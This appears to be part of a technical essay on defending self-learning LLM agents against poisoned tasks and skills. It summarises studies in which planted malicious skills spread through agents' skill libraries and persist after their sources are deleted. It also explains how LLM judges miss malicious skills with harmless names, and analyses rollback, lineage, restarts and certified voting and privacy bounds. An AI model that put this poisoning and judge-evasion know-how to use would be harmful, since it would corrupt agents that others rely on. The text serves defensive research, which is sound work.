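*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar kind of spread among coding agents that write their own skills, which in this study are small programs. For each task, the agent sees the five most similar skills in a library, writes a new skill and stores it there. The study added eight malicious skills to 232 ordinary ones, a contamination rate of about 3%, and tested six models on 153 software tasks in a sandbox with fake credentials. Depending on the model, the agent stored a new skill that reproduced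 the planted pattern on 31 to 64 of the tasks (20.3% to 41.8%). These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points higher than with harmless versions of the same skills.

Wu and colleagues then continued for five rounds, replacing half of the library (apart from the planted skills) with newly written skills each time. When the eight planted skills stayed in the library, the share of tasks on which the agent saw a malicious skill rose from 78% toward 100%. In a second version of the experiment, they removed the planted skills after the initial round:

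| Model | Attack success in round 5 ÷ initial attack success | Average growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.97 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.02 | 0.46 |

With Qwen3, attack success reached 68% although none of the attacker's own skills remained. The growth factor plays the part of c in the recursion. Wu and colleagues model it like the reproduction number of a disease:

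ρ = c · q · φ.

In this formula, c is the probability that the agent copies a malicious skill it sees, q is the number of tasks per round for which the library retrieves that skill, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. DeepSeek readily copied malicious skills, but the skills it wrote were so specialized that later tasks stopped retrieving them. The more general skills that Qwen3 and Gemma wrote kept appearing in about 65% of tasks. The formula explains this contrast well in hindsight, but it predicts poorly. Based on the initial skills, it predicted growth for all six models, but growth occurred in only two.

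A harmful rule in a prompt may spread more slowly than harmful code, because code is easier to copy than a rule is to pass on through critiques, and because these agents had to write a skill for every task. But specialization doesn't protect an agent that has a single prompt, since it reads the whole prompt for every task.

An instruction not to copy code that the task did not need, along with specific warning signs, kept attack success at or below 2.6% after five rounds. The wording mattered, since a general warning to be careful only lowered attack success from 42% to 31% in a single round with DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues also propose a quarantine, in which later tasks cannot retrieve a new skill until a trusted reviewer signs it. This stops the spread with any model, as long as the reviewer makes no mistakes, but it slows learning to the speed of the review.

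### What remains after the source is gone

A company that discovers two poisoned claims will probably start by deleting them. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of doing so. The researchers gave 65 poisoned task records to SkillX, a system that turns such records into skills, and it produced 264 skills. They then ran 25 tasks designed to call for the harmful behavior. Attack success is the share of tasks for which the system selected a skill that automatic checks judged harmful.

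| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Poisoned record in the agent's context | 17 of 25 |
| Skills made from the records | 10 of 25 |
| Same skills after deletion of the records | 8 of 25 |

Ying and colleagues describe the last two rows as showing 80% persistence. Deleting the records does not remove the skills, so the two-task difference may be chance.

The skills were also much harder to recognize as malicious than the records. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the skills. With a second system, Anything2Skill, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%, although that system produced skills from only 27 of the 65 records. Harmless-sounding names and descriptions seem to be part of the reason. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10.0% when it saw the complete skill. A company that reviews skills with a language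 model should therefore run at least one review with the names and descriptions hidden. All these tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and measured which skills the system selected, not how often an agent would have caused harm.

### Rolling back and tracing rules

Rollback restores an earlier version of the learned text. It works well if the company has kept every version and knows when the harmful rule first appeared. Suppose the expenses agent learned from its 11 groups in order, and the poisoned claims were in groups four and eight. The company would have to return to the version after group three and lose the lessons from six clean groups. It would also have to clear everything else the optimizer had saved, such as old critiques and lists of rejected edits. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can return from summaries, search indexes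 or copies after an apparent cleanup.

*GraphSkillAA* makes rollback more precise by giving each rule a permanent identifier and undoing related edits as a group, so the other edits can stay. It only undoes edits that fail its score checks, so an edit that has passed stays in place even if someone later finds that its source was poisoned. The system records the source evidence for each group of edits, and a company could use those records to add a step that removes edits from poisoned sources.

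A lineage record shows which tasks and earlier rules each rule came from. *MemLineage* (2026) keeps one for agent memory by signing every entry and storing a graph of the entries it was derived from. The graph is necessary because an agent that summarizes an attacker's document signs the summary as its own work. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, reports that recording where each entry came from helped most in recovering a poisoned memory, in tests on the author's own benchmark.

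An optimizer's record must include the learned text that the agent and critic were reading, as well as the tasks. If the waiver entered with group four, an honest claim in group six may have led the critic to extend it, and a record of tasks alone would list only that honest claim as the extended rule's source. But the agent and critic read the whole text every time, so a strict record would mark everything learned after group four as suspect, and removing it all would be the same as a full rollback. A narrower record needs an estimate of which rules mattered. *GraphSkillAA* has the agent report which rules it used, and *MemLineage* weights each link with an attribution algorithm, but either estimate could miss the link that matters.

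### Expiry and starting over

With expiry, the company deletes a rule after a set time unless something renews it. This artificially creates a contraction, since an old error can't last indefinitely. *memorywire* lets a company expire entries by age, low confidence or lack of recent use. Deleting unused skills could remove a dormant backdoor, but it could also remove a legitimate lesson about a rare situation. Checking for recent use is useless for a single prompt because the agent reads every rule on every task. Deleting one entry can also damage others. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) notes that poisoned memories are often deeply entangled with useful knowledge.

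Replacing old material quickly can even make contamination worse. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, the planted skills stayed in the library while DeepSeek's new skills replaced part of the rest each round. Attack success stayed near its initial level when 25% of the library was replaced per round, but rose to about 53% when half was replaced. At 75%, it reached 60% and was still rising after five rounds. The agent wrote the replacements after seeing malicious skills, so faster replacement added more copies of them.

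The optimizer should therefore renew a rule only if the agent scores lower on fresh tasks without it, rather than rely on critiques written under the rule's influence. This test removes every rule that does not help on clean tasks, including harmful rules that ordinary learning would keep because they do not hurt those tasks. The waiver for Harlow Catering would usually fail the test. Testing 20 rules on 50 tasks takes about 1,000 extra runs. The test would also remove a legitimate lesson about missing receipts unless the fresh tasks included a claim without a receipt, and it would keep a harmful clause inside a useful rule.

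The most thorough remedy is to delete the learned text and derive it again from the original prompt and the remaining tasks. This removes every rule that grew out of a known poisoned task, without any lineage record. The agent has to attempt the tasks again, however, because reusing old critiques could bring the contamination back. Poisoned tasks that nobody has found get another chance to plant their rules, so starting over periodically limits only what builds up between restarts. In the example with c = 1 and b = 0.1, a restart every 11 rounds would keep the error at or below 1.1. (Separate runs for each group would prevent any carry-over between groups.)

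For 55 expense claims, a fresh start takes little time and is probably the best response to a known attack. It is much less practical for a coding agent like the one in the VALVE study, whose runs took days. The new text will also differ from the old one partly by chance. Comparing the two is still useful, because a rule that appears only in the old text may have come from an earlier rule and have little support in the tasks.

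## Certified bounds on the damage

Even after a fresh start, undiscovered poisoned tasks can still do harm, and testing can't establish how much. A certificate can, because it is a proof that no choice of k poisoned tasks can push the result past a stated limit. If O(D) is the learned text that an optimizer produces from the task set D, and H is some measure of harm, a certificate has the form

H(O(D′)) ≤ L for every task set D′ that differs from D in at most k tasks.

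The 2k/n limit on shifts in a validation score is a simple example.

The word "every" covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet and attackers who know the defense. Surviving known attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness. A defender who had tested only against the simpler attack that Lin and colleagues compared with BadEvolve would have been far too confident.

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for an optimizer that learns from free-text critiques. The closest methods come from image classification, question answering and data privacy. One of them applies to the expenses agent in two ways, at least in theory.

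### Separate groups and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify image classifiers against poisoned training data. Their method has three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation on an image's own content, assigns each training image to one of G groups.
2. The training program trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. All G classifiers vote on each new image.

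Adding or removing one training image changes one group, so it changes at most one classifier and one vote. The proof assumes the worst about that classifier, namely that the attacker controls its vote completely. A switched vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the result therefore withstands

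⌊(v₁ − v₂)/2⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, one first subtracts 1 from the lead.) Replacing an image counts as two changes, since the old image leaves one group and the new one may land in another. It counts as one if the hash ignores whatever the attacker can alter. Levine and Feizi use this against false labels by grouping images without looking at their labels.

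In one experiment, 60,000 images of handwritten digits were split into 1,200 groups of about 50, and a classifier was trained on each group. A single classifier was right 77% of the time, while the vote of all the classifiers was right 95.9% of the time. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and no attacker could have changed it by adding or removing up to 448 training images.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, which is a big advantage over a validation gate. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must have no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

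### Eleven agents vote on each claim

To use this method, the company would run its optimizer 11 times, once on each group of claims, always starting from the original prompt. It would then have 11 prompts and send every new claim to 11 agents.

Suppose eight agents approve a claim and three reject it. Two poisoned tasks can spoil at most two groups. If both affected agents would otherwise have rejected the claim, the vote without poisoning would have been 6 to 5, and the company would still have approved it. With three poisoned tasks, the vote without poisoning could have been 5 to 6, so the certificate covers two poisoned tasks but not three. Even a unanimous vote of 11 to 0 is certified against at most five poisoned tasks.

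If the claim contains an attacker's trigger phrase, at most two of the eleven agents have learned to respond to it, and the rest treat it as any other odd phrase.

The company can assign each claim to a group by hashing its text. Shuffling the claims into equal groups wouldn't work, because one added claim could move many others to different groups. Hashing avoids this but makes the groups uneven, and on average about one of the 11 would contain two claims or fewer. The company could instead hash the customer's account number, which would put all of a customer's claims in the same group. The certificate would then limit the damage from two malicious accounts, however many claims each one submitted. This needs many customers, since with only 11 customers about four groups would be empty.

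Votes on free text are harder to count than approvals. If six agents answer "€22" and five answer "22 euros", a program that compares strings counts a lead of one vote, and a single spoiled group could change the winning string, though harmlessly. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish stability, where the output does not change at all, from validity, where an attacker cannot bring about a particular harmful output. The answer here isn't stable against even one changed vote, but an attacker would have to change at least four of the 11 votes before "€900" could win.

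Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on agents that choose software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups and trained a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agents call a wrong tool. The agents chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before training. On a single graphics processor, the time per answer rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although running the models in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

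In a separate experiment, they poisoned 10% of a data set and split it into only 20 groups. Probably every group contained some poison, far more than the certificate could cover. Voting still reduced attack success from as much as 49% to below 6%, so the method can help even where the certificate gives no guarantee.

### A minimum number of groups for each rule

Running 11 agents on every claim is expensive. The company could instead merge the 11 prompts into one and keep a rule only if enough groups propose it. Suppose each group's optimizer chooses its rules from a fixed list, and a program keeps every rule that at least three groups have chosen. Two poisoned tasks can change what two groups propose, with these results:

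| Groups that would propose the rule without poisoning | Result without poisoning | Result with two poisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Left out | Always left out |
| 1 or 2 | Left out | Attacker may get it in |
| 3 or 4 | Kept | Attacker may get it removed |
| 5 or more | Kept | Always kept |

Two poisoned tasks therefore can't insert a rule without help from an honest group, and they can't remove a lesson that five groups have found. In general, with a threshold of k + 1 groups, k poisoned tasks can't remove a lesson that 2k + 1 groups have found.

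A lesson that only two groups find, such as the one about missing receipts, is lost even if nobody attacks.

We have to count groups rather than critiques. One poisoned task can affect only one group, but it can affect every critique in that group if the optimizer updates the prompt between critiques.

### The closest worked case for free text

The best-developed certificate for free text comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question after reading passages from a search. An attacker who plants a web page may get a bad passage into the results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately for each passage and then combines the answers, so a bad passage can spoil only the answer based on it.

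They combine the answers in two ways. With keyword counts, a program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages. As with the rules in the table above, some keywords always survive, some never do, and the attacker may decide whether the rest survive. Xiang and colleagues generate an answer for every combination of the keywords in this last group and certify the question only if all the answers are correct.

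Next-token aggregation builds a single answer one token at a time. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token separately for each passage, and a program adds up each token's probabilities across passages. Since no probability exceeds 1, one bad passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so a token that leads by more than 1 among the honest passages is safe. In longer texts, if the lead is too small, the program uses the token the model would choose without any passages, a choice the attacker can't influence. This method needs the model's token probabilities, which hosted models often provide only in part.

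Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, with ten passages per question. With keyword counts, accuracy without an attack was 71%, slightly above the 69% of an ordinary system. Certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that the answers to 38 of the 100 questions stay correct whatever one bad passage contains.

Under two known attacks, the same system got 72% right. Its accuracy against the best possible attack must lie between 38% and 72%, but the exact value is unknown. Someone who had run only the two known attacks would have reported that attacks don't reduce the system's accuracy.

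In a multiple-choice version, the model voted among the listed answers. Accuracy was 81% without an attack, and certified accuracy was 71%. The listed answers also make the questions easier, but this 10-point loss is much smaller than the loss from 71% to 38%. This is decent evidence that a fixed list of rules would give an optimizer much better certificates than free text.

RobustRAG's task is easier than an optimizer's, though, because its passages all concern the same question, so answers from uncorrupted passages tend to agree. Critiques concern different tasks. If the expenses optimizer wrote a prompt by next-token aggregation, one critique would favor text about refunds and another text about currencies. Few tokens would have a safe lead, so most of the prompt would come from the model's own guesses.

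### How the proofs can fail

The 11 runs must be separate from start to finish. If they share 50 validation claims and two of those are poisoned, all 11 gates could accept the same harmful edit. The agents could then vote 11 to 0 for a wrong answer, which would appear to have the strongest possible certificate. To prevent this, the company would have to either split the validation claims among the groups as well, which leaves only four or five for each, or use claims it has checked itself. The same problem arises if the merged prompt becomes the starting point for another round, because every group would start with any harmful rule in it.

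Levine and Feizi also require that the same group always produce the same classifier, so they sort the data and fix the random seeds. A hosted language model may give different outputs for the same input, so the company can't check a certificate by rerunning the optimizer. The argument still holds as long as the randomness in one run does not depend on the tasks in another, because then the poisoned tasks can't affect the nine clean prompts.

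Rule matching also has to be fixed in advance, because one poisoned group's text could mislead a language model that does the matching. Some recent work uses a model for such comparisons and makes assumptions about its errors. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a language model answer from each document separately, uses another model to detect contradictions between the answers, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. This preserved the quality of long answers much better than RobustRAG did. On short biographies written by a small Llama model, it scored 73 out of 100, compared with 56 for RobustRAG and 72.6 with no defense.

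But its guarantee holds only with high probability, when there are many documents and at most a fifth of them are bad. It also assumes limits on the detector's error rates. The detector was right on about 91% of ordinary test pairs and 70% of deliberately difficult ones, and an attacker would look for the kind of text it gets wrong.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption. It filters passages using a geometric median of the changes that each passage causes inside a language model. The proof that the filter removes all poisoned passages requires each one to lie far enough from every clean passage in that model's vector space, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false passages may not. The filter did well in their experiments, including against attackers who knew how it worked, but a certificate that depends on where a model places the attacker's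 text is much weaker than one that depends only on counting.

Rewriting the rules after the vote can also undo the guarantee. Suppose a language model turns the surviving rules into a smoothly written prompt. If the attacker can decide whether each of m borderline rules survives, there are up to 2^m possible sets of rules, and each could lead to a quite different prompt. With three borderline rules, the company could generate and test all eight prompts. Xiang and colleagues do the equivalent for up to about 15 keywords, or some 33,000 combinations, and count a question as uncertified if there are more keywords than that. If the rewriting model also reads the original critiques, the attacker's text can influence the prompt directly, and there is no finite list of prompts to check.

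Finally, a certificate on which rules enter the prompt isn't a certificate on what the agent does. Suppose two honest groups propose accepting a card slip in place of a receipt. Two poisoned groups raise this to four votes, and the rule gets in. Only one rule has changed, but the agent may now decide hundreds of claims differently. Two rules that are harmless separately may also do damage together. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, certify something even further from behavior, a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift a combined vector of the retrieved text. No limit on what the model then answers follows from it. (They also write that they don't assume clean and poisoned passages are separable, but a later step in their argument relies on such an assumption.)

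Voting on answers avoids this problem because the certificate applies to the decision on each claim. For payments, this is a good reason to prefer voting over a merged prompt, despite the cost.

### Random samples from an agent's memory

The certificate that comes closest to covering learned text is for an agent's memory. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), the agent retrieves 20 relevant memory entries, picks five at random and answers, and it does this five times. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

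If one of the 20 entries is bad, a random sample of five includes it with probability 5/20, or 25%. The probability that at least three of the five samples include it is

Pr[Bin(5, 0.25) ≥ 3] = 10.4%.

Sharma assumes that every sample with the bad entry leads to a malicious answer and that no other sample does, so 10.4% is an upper limit on attack success. In 450 trials with one bad entry, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. But by the same formula, the limit rises to 40% for two bad entries and 68% for three.

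Sharma labels the answers because honest answers vary in wording, so a few identical malicious ones can win a vote on exact wording. But the certificate then also depends on the judge, and a company whose judge reliably recognizes malicious answers could discard them instead.

An agent could use its learned text in the same way if the text were a list of separate rules and each attempt used a random selection of them. But with five rules selected out of 20, each uncontaminated rule would also be missing three quarters of the time, and the agent would usually mishandle a claim that needs both the refund rule and the currency rule. Random selection works better for a memory of facts, where several entries may support the same answer, than for a set of instructions that all apply at once.

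### Limits from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for protecting people whose records are in a data set. It requires a randomized method whose results would be almost equally likely if any one record were different. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[O(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^η · Pr[O(D) ∈ S] + δ.

A small η means strong privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (Most papers write ε where this formula has η.)

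Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that this property also limits poisoning. Let S be the set of learned texts that contain a harmful rule. Poisoning k tasks amounts to k single changes in a row, and each can multiply the probability of S by at most e^η. If δ = 0, then

Pr[harm with k poisoned tasks] ≤ e^(kη) · Pr[harm with none].

To make the harmful rule τ times as likely, an attacker therefore has to poison at least ln(τ)/η tasks. If the rule has a 1% chance of appearing without an attack, these are the limits:

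| Poisoned tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| η = 0.71 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 35% | No limit |

At η = 0.71, seven poisoned tasks are enough to make the guarantee empty.

The limit works best against rules that would almost never appear without poisoning. If the waiver for Harlow Catering had a one-in-a-million chance without poisoning, two poisoned tasks could raise it only to about four in a million at η = 0.71. With δ = 0.00001, the allowance for exceptions adds 30 in a million. The limit protects far less against plausible rules. If a rule accepting card slips had a 20% chance without poisoning, two poisoned tasks could raise it to 83%.

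Unlike a vote threshold, this limit requires no matching of rules and covers everything the agent does with the learned text. But it holds only if the whole optimizer is private, and ordinary critiques are not, because a single critique can add a sentence to the prompt that would almost certainly not have appeared otherwise.

*DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a private prompt optimizer that could supply the guarantee, with η at most 0.71 and δ = 0.00001 for 200 records. The optimizer keeps several prompts and has a language model write variations of the best ones. It then scores each variation on ten random records and adds noise to the score. The rewriting model never sees the records or any feedback on them, so the method achieves privacy by not using critiques.

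On GSM8K math problems, DP-ES reached 88.1%, compared with 95.0% for TextGrad without privacy. DP-OPT, an older private method that builds prompts word by word from noisy counts, averaged 49.5% and varied widely between runs.

The optimizer in DP-ES probably learned very little from the records, despite the good result. Liu and colleagues' settings add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. If one prompt is right 90% of the time and another 50%, the better one gets the higher noisy score only about 61% of the time. Most of the accuracy presumably comes from the language model's ability to write sensible prompts for math problems without any data. That ability would help much less with a company's own expense rules.

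A designer could keep a limited form of critique by having each critique vote for one edit on a fixed list and adding noise to the counts. Replacing one task can move a vote from one edit to another, so the standard method adds noise with an average size of 2/η votes, which is 2.8 votes at η = 0.71 and 20 votes at η = 0.1. The most popular edit in the expenses example had nine votes, so only the weaker setting, η = 0.71, would leave anything to learn from. Each further round of votes also weakens the privacy guarantee, which loosens the limit on poisoning.

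### What a certificate costs

Voting on answers takes 11 model calls per claim for as long as the agent is in use, while a merged prompt takes one. RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system because each of its calls reads one passage instead of ten. Voting on expense claims would not get this saving, since all 11 agents have to read the whole claim. Running the optimizer separately on 11 groups takes roughly as much compute as running it once on all 55 claims, if each run makes the same number of passes through its data.

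Small groups also make each prompt worse. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small color photographs, show how this can defeat the purpose:

| Groups | Photographs per group | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None |

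Using more groups raises the highest possible certificate, but here it weakened the classifiers so much that the certificates got smaller. With 1,000 groups, the vote was wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack.

The expenses agent needs a lead of about five votes to withstand two poisoned tasks, however the claims are grouped. With 55 groups of one claim each, a vote of 30 to 25 would be enough. With 11 groups of five, it takes 8 to 3, and with five groups of 11, the vote has to be unanimous. The best group size depends on how many claims the optimizer needs to write a decent prompt.

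*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general rule. If even the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to get an answer right, then the number of poisoned examples that a set of n can tolerate is roughly proportional to n/m. If the conjecture is true, splitting and voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. Prompt optimizers look promising as efficient learners, since TextGrad improved prompts with only 36 examples, but it is an open question whether five are enough. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates from the same data by using each example in several classifiers in a structured way, though one poisoned example then affects several votes.

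Losing rare lessons is the hardest drawback to avoid. At most two of the 11 agents learn to ask for a missing receipt, so the other nine may approve a new claim that arrives without one. If they do, the vote is 9 to 2, and the certificate is correct that no three poisoned tasks could have changed the decision, even though the decision is wrong. The company can prevent this mistake by writing the receipt rule into the prompt that all 11 runs start with, but only if it already knows the rule.
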